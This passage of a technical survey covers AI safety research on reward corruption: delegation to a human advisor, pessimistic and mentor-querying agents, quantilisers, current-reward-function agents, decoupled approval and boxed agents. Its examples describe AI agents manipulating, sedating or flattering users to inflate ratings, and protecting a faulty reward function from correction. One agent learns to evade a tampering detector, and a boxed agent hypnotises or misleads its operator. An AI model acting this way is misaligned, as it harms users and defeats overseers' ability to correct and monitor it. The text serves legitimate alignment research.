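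If both bottles are harmless, she will usually take a blue tablet at some point, which rules out "blue is harmful" and lets the robot switch. There is a 1 in 128 chance that she takes white seven times in a row, in which case the robot forgoes 0.1 reward a day forever, but nobody is hurt. A dangerous error would be to discard the only hypothesis under which she would never take a certain tablet when that hypothesis is true. That cannot happen here, because if the hypothesis is true, every choice she makes supports it.

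The example also shows that the robot must start with at least one hypothesis in which a tablet could affect her judgement. Without one, the check would not have blocked any action.

### Assuming the worst

An agent that considers only a few hypotheses may well miss the danger that matters. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that can consider infinitely many. Its set of possible environments, or world-models, need only be countable, and can include every environment whose probabilities a computer can approximate. The environments need no fixed set of states, and what happens next may depend on the entire past.

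At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Suppose the email assistant is considering a new writing style. In two models, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the new style has a value of 0.9. In a third, with a probability of 0.1, the new style ruins the user's judgement and has a value of 0. The ordinary style has a value of 0.5 in all three.

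The expected value of the new style is 0.81, so an agent maximising expected value would adopt it. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent must include all three models. The worst case for the new style is then 0, so the agent keeps the ordinary style. With β at 0.8, the first two models are enough, and the agent adopts the new style. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier experiment in which preparing for the very worst did more harm than good. Designers can use β to make an agent less pessimistic than that.

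Such an agent would rarely try anything new by itself, so it learns new behaviour from a human mentor. At each step, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor, who chooses the action. For example, if the two values are 0.9 and 0.5 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.2. It always defers if its own worst-case value is 0.

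Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor approaches zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event in a broad class, the designers can choose the set of world-models and β to make the probability that the agent causes it before the mentor does as small as they like.

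"The user's judgement is impaired" could be such an event, and the designers would not need to define impairment. This is a considerable advantage over DRL, where every hypothesis has to specify which states are corrupt. However, the sufficient value of β depends on the event, so designers who can't describe the event can't calculate how much pessimism they need.

The protection also ends once there is a precedent. Suppose the user takes a strong sedative on her own one evening and rates everything five stars. The theorem no longer covers sedating her, and the assistant has seen that sedation goes with high reward. Since the assistant tries to maximise the reward it observes, it may become more likely to sedate her.

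Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a human who only watches the agent and intervenes. A person might never cause a complicated disaster herself, yet fail to recognise one that a machine is starting to cause. Both the pessimistic agent and DRL avoid this problem by asking what she would do, instead of asking her to approve what the agent would do.

The main obstacle is that updating beliefs over so many world-models is computationally intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealisation that practical methods might approximate.

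### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and his co-authors avoid this problem by doing without Bayesian inference. In their 2024 paper, the agent instead measures how far the present state is from states in which a mentor has already shown it what to do. Write μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *a* in state *s*, and m(s) for the mentor's action there. The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that for some constant *L* and any two states,

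|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Using the mentor's action from a state at distance 0.01 can therefore reduce safety by at most 0.01 × *L*. In one of their examples, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a suitable description of the state would have to place the two spots far apart.

This assumption is not enough by itself, because many small risks add up. In their impossibility proof, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible states into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking the mentor in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent faces a million random states but can ask in only a few sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk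 of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but after half a million of them the agent has only about a 4 in a million chance of having avoided catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, the agent can train a predictor of the mentor's actions, which limits the number of wrong actions it takes. It asks the mentor at random from time to time to keep the predictor accurate. Before following a prediction, the agent finds the nearest state in which the mentor has demonstrated the same action, and asks the mentor if that state is too far away. This check limits the harm that each wrong action can do.

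The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe. It ends with the question of whether an agent that can make irreversible mistakes and gets only one attempt could also earn high reward while asking its mentor for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues answered yes the following year. They split the agent's regret into two parts: how much worse its states are than those the mentor would have reached, and how much worse its actions are in the states it does reach. An agent with a general ability to avoid catastrophe keeps both parts small.

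If a state takes *n* numbers to describe, both the regret over *T* steps and the number of questions are of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), ignoring constants and a logarithm. For *n* = 1 this is *T*^(3/4), the same rate as in DRL, and the agent would ask a question on about 1 percent of 100 million steps. That rises to about 43 percent for *n* = 10 and 91 percent for *n* = 100. Describing a user and her correspondence realistically would probably take far more than 100 numbers. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when *n* is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them considerably.

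They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and that remains a major open problem. The difficulty is especially serious when the evaluator is human. If a message that manipulates her looks almost the same as a harmless one, the agent will treat the situation as familiar and won't ask.

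### What the methods require

Plaut and colleagues compare their result with Kosoy's and stress that she assumes a finite number of states, whereas a real agent never meets exactly the same state twice. They also write that her regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. Her published bound explicitly includes the number of hypotheses, not the number of states, though a larger environment will usually need more hypotheses.

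| | DRL | Pessimistic agent | Asking in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must include the truth | A finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor | Countable sets of world-models and mentor policies | A simple, known class of mentor policies |
| What else it assumes | The advisor never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | Rewards stay above some positive minimum | The mentor's actions carry over to similar states |
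| What the agent's reward approaches | That of the best policy, at a known rate | At least that of the mentor, at no stated rate | That of the mentor, at a known rate |
| Main obstacle | The bound grows faster than N^1.5 | Computing the beliefs | Many dimensions, and the need for perfect distances |

The choice between them also depends on how much the designers trust the reward. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so a false reward can't mislead it. Because it would behave the same way whatever the reward function was, the regret bound holds for true reward. But it aims only to match its mentor, so if she answers the user's email badly, it will learn to do the same.

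A DRL agent can do better than its advisor because it looks for the best of the actions the advisor might take, but it needs hypotheses that correctly identify the corrupt states. In the two-bottle example, the robot could learn from the advisor's choice only because it knew she would never take the harmful tablet. If she might sometimes take it by mistake, seeing her take a white tablet on the first morning would not prove that white was safe.

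## What if the human advisor makes mistakes or is misled?

The guarantees for delegation require an advisor who never takes an action that leads into a trap or a corrupt state. Even a tiny chance that she will take one can remove this protection. Suppose the evaluator in the two-bottle example picks the harmful tablet by mistake one time in a thousand, and both of the robot's hypotheses allow for this. The robot may take an action without asking if every hypothesis gives her some chance of taking it. Both tablets now meet this condition, so the robot doesn't ask on the first morning. It picks one of its two hypotheses at random and acts on it, which gives it a 50 percent chance of drugging her.

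Here the designers could fix the check by making the robot delegate to her unless every hypothesis gives her at least a 1 percent chance of taking the action. The robot would then delegate on the first morning, and she would pick the harmless tablet 99.9 percent of the time. That choice would lower the probability of the false hypothesis to 0.1 percent, and with η at 1 percent, the robot would discard that hypothesis. The risk of harm would fall to her error rate of one in a thousand. But the fix works only if she makes fatal mistakes much more rarely than she takes the best action. Kosoy's theorem does not cover this fix, because the theorem assumes that she makes no fatal mistakes.

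### How careful must the advisor be?

Shah objected that the guarantee depends on the advisor never going anywhere the reward could be hacked. Kosoy agreed that if Shah meant an advisor who avoids most corruption but not all of it, the model was extremely simplified. Shah said this was closer to his objection but not exactly it.

The requirement is milder than Shah's wording suggests, because the advisor may work near a fault as long as she never triggers it. Never triggering it is still difficult, but Kosoy had already relaxed that condition in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay about agents that must learn the reward function from an advisor who knows it. This advisor may take bad actions, but the more value an action loses, the less likely she is to take it. If an action loses a share L of all future value, and β measures how rational the advisor is, then the action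 is at most e^(−βL) times as likely as her most likely action.

Suppose the agent plans about 1,000 rounds ahead and β is 100. An action that wastes one round's reward has an L of about 0.001, so the advisor may take it 90 percent as often as her favourite action. An action that destroys half of all future value is at most e^−50 times as likely as her favourite, or about 2 in 10^22. A reader of the essay asked how the method could be safe when the advisor always has some chance of falling into a trap. In this model, that chance is positive but negligible.

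According to the theorem, the agent can obtain nearly all the achievable value if β grows faster than t^(2/3), where *t* is the number of rounds it plans ahead. Another reader explained that the exponent arises because the agent delegates up to about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time through the advisor's imperfect choices, while its own mistakes lose about as much in total. The loss is therefore of order t^(2/3)/β. With *t* at 1,000 and β at 100, the loss is about 1, which is all the achievable value, so the advisor would have to be even more careful.

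People often make harmful mistakes because they don't foresee the harm. Kosoy concedes that the theorem's advisor must in some sense know the true environment, and adds a version in which she only has beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible according to her beliefs. So an evaluator who wrongly believes that the blue tablets are the safe ones will get blue tablets. Kosoy argues that this is the most one can expect, since building such an agent is still the best strategy from the advisor's point of view.

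### Corruption by degrees

The same essay assumes that the advisor is extremely anxious to avoid being corrupted. She must act as if the agent would do the worst possible thing forever once she was corrupted. Kosoy called this much too strong, because by then the agent might know enough to notice the corruption and carry on without her.

Later in 2017 Kosoy replaced this condition with one that allows partial corruption, and proved that the theorem still holds. Suppose an impaired advisor underestimates the loss from each bad action by up to δ. The new condition requires her to have been reluctant enough about the steps that led to her impairment to offset these errors. If the agent plans 1,000 rounds ahead and δ is 0.0001, the errors add up to about 0.1, so she must have treated those steps as if they lost at least an extra tenth of all future value.

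This covers a user who foresees the danger. It helps much less if her assistant flatters her a little more each day, because she would have to take all the later harm into account when she accepted the first small compliment.

### Emergencies the advisor cannot handle

Even a very careful advisor may be unable to prevent a catastrophe that is already under way. Suppose an intruder trying to take over the rating program has a one in a thousand chance each day of succeeding permanently. Each day of delay then loses some long-term value on average. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* points out that an advisor who never loses long-term value would have to respond optimally to such a threat.

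Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* divides the uncorrupted states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending. The advisor has to be sane only in the safe states. In the dangerous ones, her actions may "leak" long-term value at a limited rate. The regret bound depends on the discount factor, that rate, and how long the best policy would need to end the danger.

If the evaluator would take 2,000 days to shut the intruder out alone, she has about a 14 percent chance of doing so before he succeeds. An agent that learned from her and finished in 20 days would have a 98 percent chance. Kosoy proves that in some limiting cases the agent averts the catastrophe with a probability close to 1, even though the advisor alone would fail. MIRI mentioned this result in its 2019 notice as one that the paper did not include. Because the bound depends on how quickly the danger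 can end, it suits an advisor who temporarily faces a problem she can't handle better than one who is always slightly unreliable.

### Where do the hypotheses come from?

Shah suspected that his real objection was that the agent must start with the right set of hypotheses. Finding that set seemed to him the main difficulty. Kosoy answered that the set should ultimately resemble the *universal prior*, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. Kosoy argued that any highly intelligent agent needs something similar just to be capable. Such an agent must also model people to understand the world, so modelling the advisor should not be much harder.

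Shah thought this was wrong but had trouble saying why. It seemed to him that a real system's prior would contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior. Kosoy replied that it does not matter whether the prior is explicit. Kosoy used "an algorithm's prior" to mean roughly the probability distribution for which one can prove the best regret bound.

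Kosoy's answer is convincing about the check itself, which only needs predictions of what the advisor might do. An agent that predicts people well already has those. But the regret bound may not be useful with such a large prior. The bound for DRL grows faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and thirty unknown bits make N about a billion.

Kosoy's overview of this research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes two further problems, one of which arises even without traps. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent enters a password of 30 binary digits. Apart from the password, this environment is very simple, so the universal prior assigns it a non-negligible probability. The agent needs about 500 million attempts on average, but regret is measured against an agent that knows the password from the start. Kosoy proposes redefining regret so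 that the agent is compared only with one that knows the environment's structure but not its random details.

The other problem is that an agent with limited computing power can consider only some hypotheses, and these will usually not include the true one. Most guarantees for DRL assume that they do. Shah's objection therefore remains open, although Kosoy may be right that capable agents would face the same difficulty anyway.

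### A machine the advisor does not recognise

Shah also gave the example of an agent that has learned that its reward comes from making paperclips and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything it can reach into paperclips. Shah called the weakness *nearest unblocked strategies*, meaning that an agent kept from one harmful plan may find a similar one that nothing rules out.

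Kosoy replied that the agent could not do anything strange and complicated that the advisor didn't understand, because the advisor would not do it herself. This holds even if she fails to recognise the finished gadget, because the agent's test is whether she would have built it.

But an agent builds a gadget one small step at a time. Suppose there are 20 steps, and the advisor has a 50% chance of taking each one herself because each looks harmless, like tightening a screw. Every step passes the check, although her chance of taking all 20 is only about one in a million. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that she would never take the fatal step, but a real person who didn't know what she was building would have no reason to stop.

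Kosoy's rule would also block good plans that are complicated, and the proposed remedy is a diary. The advisor writes down her thoughts and reasoning as part of her normal activity, and acts on a complicated plan only after explaining it there. Because the agent may do only what she might do, it must also explain its plans in the diary, in terms she can understand and finds convincing. The paperclip agent would have to give a reason for the gadget before building it.

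The diary limits manipulation because every entry has to be one the advisor could have written. This excludes text that exploits some quirk of her brain, or a proof too long for her to follow. It doesn't exclude selective argument, as Kosoy admitted. The agent could write down every argument she might have thought of for a position and none of the arguments against it. If each of her own entries were equally likely to favour either side, she would write ten in a row for that position only about once in a thousand times, but the rule would still allow all ten because she could have written each of them.

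### Assuming that people judge debates well

In a scheme called *learning by teaching*, an agent advises a person and watches how her behaviour changes. If the change lasts, the agent infers that the advice was useful. However, clever but one-sided advice could also produce a lasting change. To deal with this problem, Kosoy turned to *AI debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human. Kosoy uses the debate as an assumption about human behaviour and needs only one AI.

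Methods that learn values from behaviour usually assume that people act almost optimally for their own goals. Learning by teaching assumed this only of people who receive optimal advice. Kosoy's new assumption is that a person acts almost optimally after seeing a debate in which at least one side gives optimal advice. A single agent with this assumption in its prior can write both sides of the debate itself, and has a reason to, because it expects the person to decide well after a debate but not after a one-sided argument.

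A known method for settling hard questions relies on a similar assumption. To find out who would win from a given chess position, a judge can ask two players to each name a winner and, if they disagree, have them play from that position. The judge reaches the right answer as long as one of them is honest and plays perfectly. If both are dishonest, the judge has no guarantee of a right answer.

Kosoy states the assumption and sketches why one AI is enough, but proves no regret bound. The assumption may also be false of real people, who can prefer a better-expressed falsehood to the truth. Even a strong result about debate might not be enough where a single mistake can't be undone. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that some debate proposals establish honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, and asks how to restrict what a system can do in the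 rest.

### Is delegation just cheaper review?

Shah finally asked whether the method is any safer than having a human review all of the agent's actions, or only reduces the effort of such review. Kosoy answered that the current version more or less does the latter, assuming a very conservative reviewer.

That answer is a bigger concession than necessary. An advisor in DRL never sees what the agent would have done, so the agent can't persuade her to approve it. The diary weakens this protection because it lets the agent argue its case. The advisor's workload also matters, since a person could choose 100 actions but couldn't review 100 million.

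Kosoy also described a "soft" version that would limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from the advisor's, instead of dividing actions into allowed and forbidden ones. The agent would then act as the advisor would at her best. The idea builds on quantilisation.

### Quantilisation

A *quantiliser* starts from a distribution of options that its designers trust, such as the replies a sensible person might write. It ranks them by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction. Suppose it uses the best tenth. Each option in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and every other option has probability zero. For any event *A*,

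P(*A* under the quantiliser) ≤ 10 × P(*A* under the trusted distribution)

If one reply in a thousand would impair the user, the quantiliser sends such a reply at most one time in a hundred, even if all the harmful replies are at the top of its ranking. In that case, an agent that always chose the highest-ranked reply would send a harmful one every time.

The designers do not need to know which replies are harmful, but the method has two drawbacks. Using the best hundredth would give better replies but multiply the risk by up to 100. The risk also builds up over repeated choices. Over 100 independent replies, the person's chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent, while the quantiliser's could be as high as 63 percent.

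Everitt and colleagues, who take the idea from Jessica Taylor's work of 2016, applied it to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. They assume, as before, that the agent can reach and stay in any state and that good states are plentiful. If at most *q* of |S| states are corrupt and δ is 1 − √(*q*/|S|), they prove that the average regret per step is at most

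1 − (1 − √(*q*/|S|))²

Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most one is corrupt. The threshold δ is then about 0.968, and at least about 32 states reach it. The agent has at most a 3.2 percent chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise gets a true reward of at least 0.968. Its regret is at most about 0.06, whereas an agent that maximised observed reward could lose nearly all the reward available. If a tenth of the states were corrupt, the bound would be a much weaker 0.53.

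They also tested the agent on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one to four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
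| 1 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. When there were several goal tiles, the quantiliser did far better, though its results varied widely between runs because it could still pick the corrupt tile and stay there. With only one goal tile, the lower threshold worked better, although the formula does not recommend it. The formula assumes there are many good states, and this grid has few.

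Ordinary randomness does not give the same protection as a quantiliser. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to an uncorrupted state and many others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that sometimes acts at random will mostly end up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser chooses evenly between the two states.

However, their quantiliser does not help an agent that must stay out of corrupt states, because it enters all of them before it chooses. That is tolerable if the corruption comes from a wet sensor, but not if it comes from a scrambled brain. They also give a version for environments where the agent cannot stay in one place, but call it unsuitable for practical use because it must estimate the value of every policy first.

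### Staying close to the advisor

Kosoy's soft version would use the advisor's own behaviour as the trusted distribution, so the agent could learn to avoid a corrupt state without visiting it. *Rényi divergence* is a family of measures of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Kosoy suggests something like the strictest of these measures, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same outcome. For a quantiliser that samples from the best tenth of the trusted distribution, this is ln 10, or about 2.3.

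If the advisor loses long-term value or becomes corrupted only slowly, an agent whose behaviour stays close enough to hers can do so only slowly too. Such a limit would cover gradual corruption and remove the need for a perfect advisor.

The limit has to apply to whole courses of action. If each of the 20 steps in building the gadget could become ten times as likely, the whole plan could become up to 10^20 times as likely, so the limit would not constrain it. If the entire plan could become at most ten times as likely, its probability would rise from one in a million to at most ten in a million. The same limit would keep the probability of the one-sided diary below 1 percent.

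The limit would also exclude an excellent plan that the advisor had only a one in a million chance of carrying out. An agent meant to avert catastrophes that the advisor cannot may need such a plan. Kosoy hoped that the agent could converge to the best policy within the limit, but did not prove this and described it as a direction for future work.

### Progress by 2023 and since

By 2023 Kosoy thought the research programme had gone well for the effort invested, but that most of the work remained to be done. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists traps, where a mistake is permanent, among the open problems. When traps are possible, even approximating the best plan is *NP-hard*, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, even with only a few deterministic hypotheses. It is also unclear what learning should mean in an environment with traps.

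One direction it suggests is to start with actions the designers know are safe. Trying these may reveal more safe actions, which may in turn reveal others. One could then compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it can discover in this way. With a rich prior, the agent could rarely be sure that a new action was safe, and Kosoy expects that guaranteeing optimal behaviour would then be intractable.

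The overview also outlines a complete alignment proposal, in which an agent works out a user's goals from her behaviour before it begins to influence her, so changing her afterwards would not change those goals. Kosoy describes the proposal as informal and fairly speculative.

In a later update, which looks ahead to 2025, Kosoy reports new results on topics including decision-making under uncertainty and bargaining between agents, but none on an advisor who errs. The search for a set of hypotheses that is both rich and computationally manageable was still "very much open".

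UK AISI says it knows of no prior work on that search. It also asks whether an overseer that might itself be influenced could decline to judge unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. Plaut and colleagues have a related guarantee for the agent rather than the overseer, but they measure regret relative to the agent's mentor, so an agent that repeats the mentor's fatal mistake has no regret.

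## Can the incentive to corrupt the reward be removed?

Delegation keeps an agent out of corrupt states by relying on a person who can avoid them. Another approach is to leave those states reachable but design the agent so that it gains nothing by entering them. In their 2019 paper on tampering, Everitt and colleagues preferred this approach to isolating or encrypting the reward channel, because they expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

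On a causal definition, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. An agent therefore has a reason to tamper only if a chain of causes runs from its actions, through the reward channel, to the rewards it maximises. If the designers break that chain, the reason disappears, however capable the agent becomes.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

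The email assistant can raise its future reward in two ways. It can write a good reply, which changes the state of the world to one that the reward function scores highly, or it can rewrite the program that converts stars into rewards so that every state gets a high score. A standard agent maximises the total reward it will receive, and both methods increase that total.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* closes the second route. At every step, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with the reward function it has at that moment. Suppose honest work receives a reward of 0.8 per step under the present program. If the assistant rewrote the program and stopped working, the new program would give 1 per step, but the present one would score the unanswered mail at 0. A standard agent compares 0.8 with 1 and rewrites the program, whereas an agent that uses its current function compares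 0.8 with 0 and answers the mail. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can change any part of their own code.

An agent that uses its present reward function to score future outcomes still has a reason to prevent changes to that function, if it takes into account how they would affect its later actions. If someone changes the function tomorrow, the agent will act differently from then on, and the present function scores the results of those actions too.

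The paper illustrates this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. It becomes correct if the agent passes the square where the user stands. On two other squares, the agent can itself change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. In the table, there are one diamond and two rocks, each worth either +1 or −1.

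| Agent | What it does | Score by the function then in force | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 and brings in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, planning for changes to it | Avoids the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignoring changes to it | Passes the user and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that plans for changes to its reward function gets the lowest true reward, because it protects a mistaken function from correction. The agent that ignores such changes chooses each action as if its current function were permanent. It neither seeks out nor avoids the user, so it accepts the correction when it passes her. However, it may act inconsistently, for instance by bringing in rocks and later pushing them out again.

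The grid contains two kinds of tampering. An agent that directly changes the rewards tampers with the reward function. An agent that walks around the user tampers with the feedback that trains the function, which it can do without changing any code. An assistant that drugs its user also tampers with feedback in this way if her ratings then train the reward function to score everything highly.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive for either kind, provided that the function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A program on a server may meet this condition, but a person's judgement does not, because she also uses it to decide what to buy and whom to trust, and an agent might alter it to influence those decisions.

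Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that learn from feedback but gain nothing by distorting it. One kind, which includes CIRL, treats the user's feedback as evidence of what she wants, so drugging her would only make the evidence less informative. But the agent still has a reason to seek better evidence, which could lead it to interrogate her by force. Its designers must specify in advance how her feedback depends on what she wants, including when she is impaired, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this relationship from data.

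In another design, the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as sending only plain replies. Ratings that the assistant obtained by manipulation then don't count. But if the user has a stroke that she would also have had under that policy, her impaired ratings still count.

An agent can still deceive a reward function without changing it. If the function scores camera images, the current function will give a high score to a future in which a photograph of diamonds covers the lens. The proposed remedy is to apply the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the images, since an agent that put up the photograph has the information to know that the diamonds are not real. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

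Because accidents can happen, designers must choose between the two current-function agents. The one that plans for changes would protect its reward program from a bug like the flipped sign, but it would also resist a legitimate correction. The one that ignores changes would accept both the bug and the correction. Either agent must apply its current function to the futures it imagines. If the evaluator is a person, the agent can't ask her to rate each one, so the designers would need a program trained on her past ratings. An accident could then corrupt that program only through the ratings she gave afterwards.

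### Asking about one action while taking another

Many learning algorithms have no model of the world with which to predict future outcomes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapts two standard algorithms of this kind. The agents learn from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how desirable an action is, given its long-term consequences. An agent can therefore choose the action with the highest approval without planning ahead. At each step, it draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and learns only from the supervisor's score for the other. This is a form of decoupled feedback in which the query is about the current state but a separately chosen action.

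Suppose the email assistant can send an honest reply, which deserves an approval of 0.6, or a manipulative one, which deserves 0.1. The manipulative reply pleases the user so much that she adds 1 to whatever score she gives next. If the assistant asks her to score the reply it has just sent, the honest one gets 0.6 and the manipulative one gets 1.1, so the assistant learns to manipulate her.

Suppose it draws the question separately and sends manipulative replies half the time. Half of the answers are too high by 1, whichever reply it asks about. On average, the honest reply scores 1.1 and the manipulative one 0.6, so the honest reply keeps its lead of 0.5. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in the policy gradient version, such a bonus doesn't change the expected update. A bonus that goes equally to every action can't make all of them more likely, since their probabilities must add up to 1.

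The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the number the agent receives as feedback, so an agent that moves a block changes its feedback. In the main task, the agent should collect small apples worth 1 each and then a large one worth 10 from behind a locked door. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

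| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with a secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

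The comparison agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent presumably reflects accidental collisions. The best decoupled agent matched that figure. These results are averages over only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tested the decoupling but not whether people can judge actions that well.

A detector can fail when an agent is penalised for triggering it. The detector caught every episode in which a standard agent tampered, even though its training data included no episodes from that agent. But the agent that lost reward whenever the detector fired learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the alarm that would have ended the episode.

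Even a decoupled agent can acquire an incentive to corrupt its reward by accident. When a Q-learning agent favours manipulation, it both manipulates more and queries manipulation more, so it often requests feedback on manipulation while manipulation is inflating that feedback. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues gave less weight to feedback on actions that the agent queries often. In a test with two actions, the agent chose the right one more than 80 percent of the time in 98 percent of runs with the correction, and in 15 percent of runs without it.

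The proofs require the corruption to shift every answer in a state by the same amount. The agent learns nothing if the corruption replaces every answer with the same number, and it can learn the wrong thing if the corruption favours particular answers. Suppose a user initially scores flattery 0.1 and honesty 0.6, but a flattering reply makes her fond of flattery, so that she then adds 1 to her score for flattery alone. If the assistant flatters with probability *p*, flattery scores 0.1 + *p* on average and honesty still scores 0.6, so flattery scores higher once *p* exceeds one half.

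The researchers call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and suspect that a guarantee may still be possible if the agent rarely chooses them. Choosing them rarely would not be enough if their effect on the user were permanent, because after a single flattering reply she would score flattery at 1.1 and honesty at 0.6 from then on.

Uesato and colleagues also say that their agents can be expected not to pursue corruption, but not to actively avoid it. An untrained assistant may send the message that scrambles its user's brain because it has not yet learned anything. The researchers describe a variant in which the supervisor scores each action before the agent takes it and can block it, but they consider this impractical.

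The method does not depend on what caused the corruption, so it works the same way for accidents. If a head injury makes the user rate every reply one star higher, the assistant still learns the right ranking, but it learns to write bad replies if the injury makes her prefer them.

### Making the agent indifferent

Making an agent ignore changes to its reward function is one of a wider family of methods. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) collects ways to adjust an agent's reward so that it is indifferent to whether a certain event happens. One of them, the *corrective reward*, compensates the agent for what it loses when its reward function changes and cancels what it gains. Suppose the assistant expects 30 from its remaining work if its present user keeps rating it, and 50 if a more generous person takes over. At the handover it receives a corrective reward of 30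 − 50 = −20. It can then expect a total of 30 either way, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the handover.

The paper's running example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns reward by serving drinks to anyone who wears one. It learns to give everybody a wristband. One solution bases the reward for drinks on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for proof of age. Another gives reward only for a randomly chosen one in a hundred guests, whom a human checks. The robot can't predict who will be checked, so it does best to treat every guest as if a check were coming.

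These methods work poorly when an evaluator is impaired by accident. A corrective reward can be given only after somebody notices the change, so if an evaluator had a stroke and nobody noticed, the assistant would keep learning from her ratings as before. Even if somebody did notice, indifference would give the assistant no reason to protect her. The paper names an agent that actively helps people improve its reward as a goal for further research. It also warns that the corrective reward is fragile, because an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting it.

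### Limiting how far ahead the agent looks

Many plans to corrupt a reward take effort now and bring reward later, so an agent that ignores later reward has no reason to pursue them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed agent that cares only about the reward in its current episode. A human operator sits with it in a closed room and sets its rewards. If the door opens, the episode ends and the agent receives no more reward from it. Unlike Cohen's agent with the camera and the piece of paper, this agent has no use for power outside the room, because the episode would end before it could use that power to gain reward.

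Under the paper's assumptions, the agent becomes human-level intelligent and unambitious in the limit. The researchers offer only informal arguments for the period before that, and they call the agent impractical. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which also presents the result, calls it impractical too.

The operator is inside the room with the agent. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the agent would manipulate the operator's mind if that maximized its reward, and Cohen agreed that there was no guarantee about what happens to the operator. The reader thought it more than 90 percent likely that, if the conversations were long enough, the best strategy would be something like hypnosis or talking the operator into a generous world view. Cohen suggested adding a second operator who watches the first for signs of hypnosis and whose only power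 is to end the episode. The reader worried that blocking one form of manipulation after another would eventually select for a form with lasting effects outside the room.

The door can also make the agent's answers less honest. If the operator asks whether certain symptoms need emergency treatment, the agent has a reason to say no, because the operator would leave if it said yes. The design removes only the agent's interest in the outside world, so it does not protect an operator who falls ill by accident.

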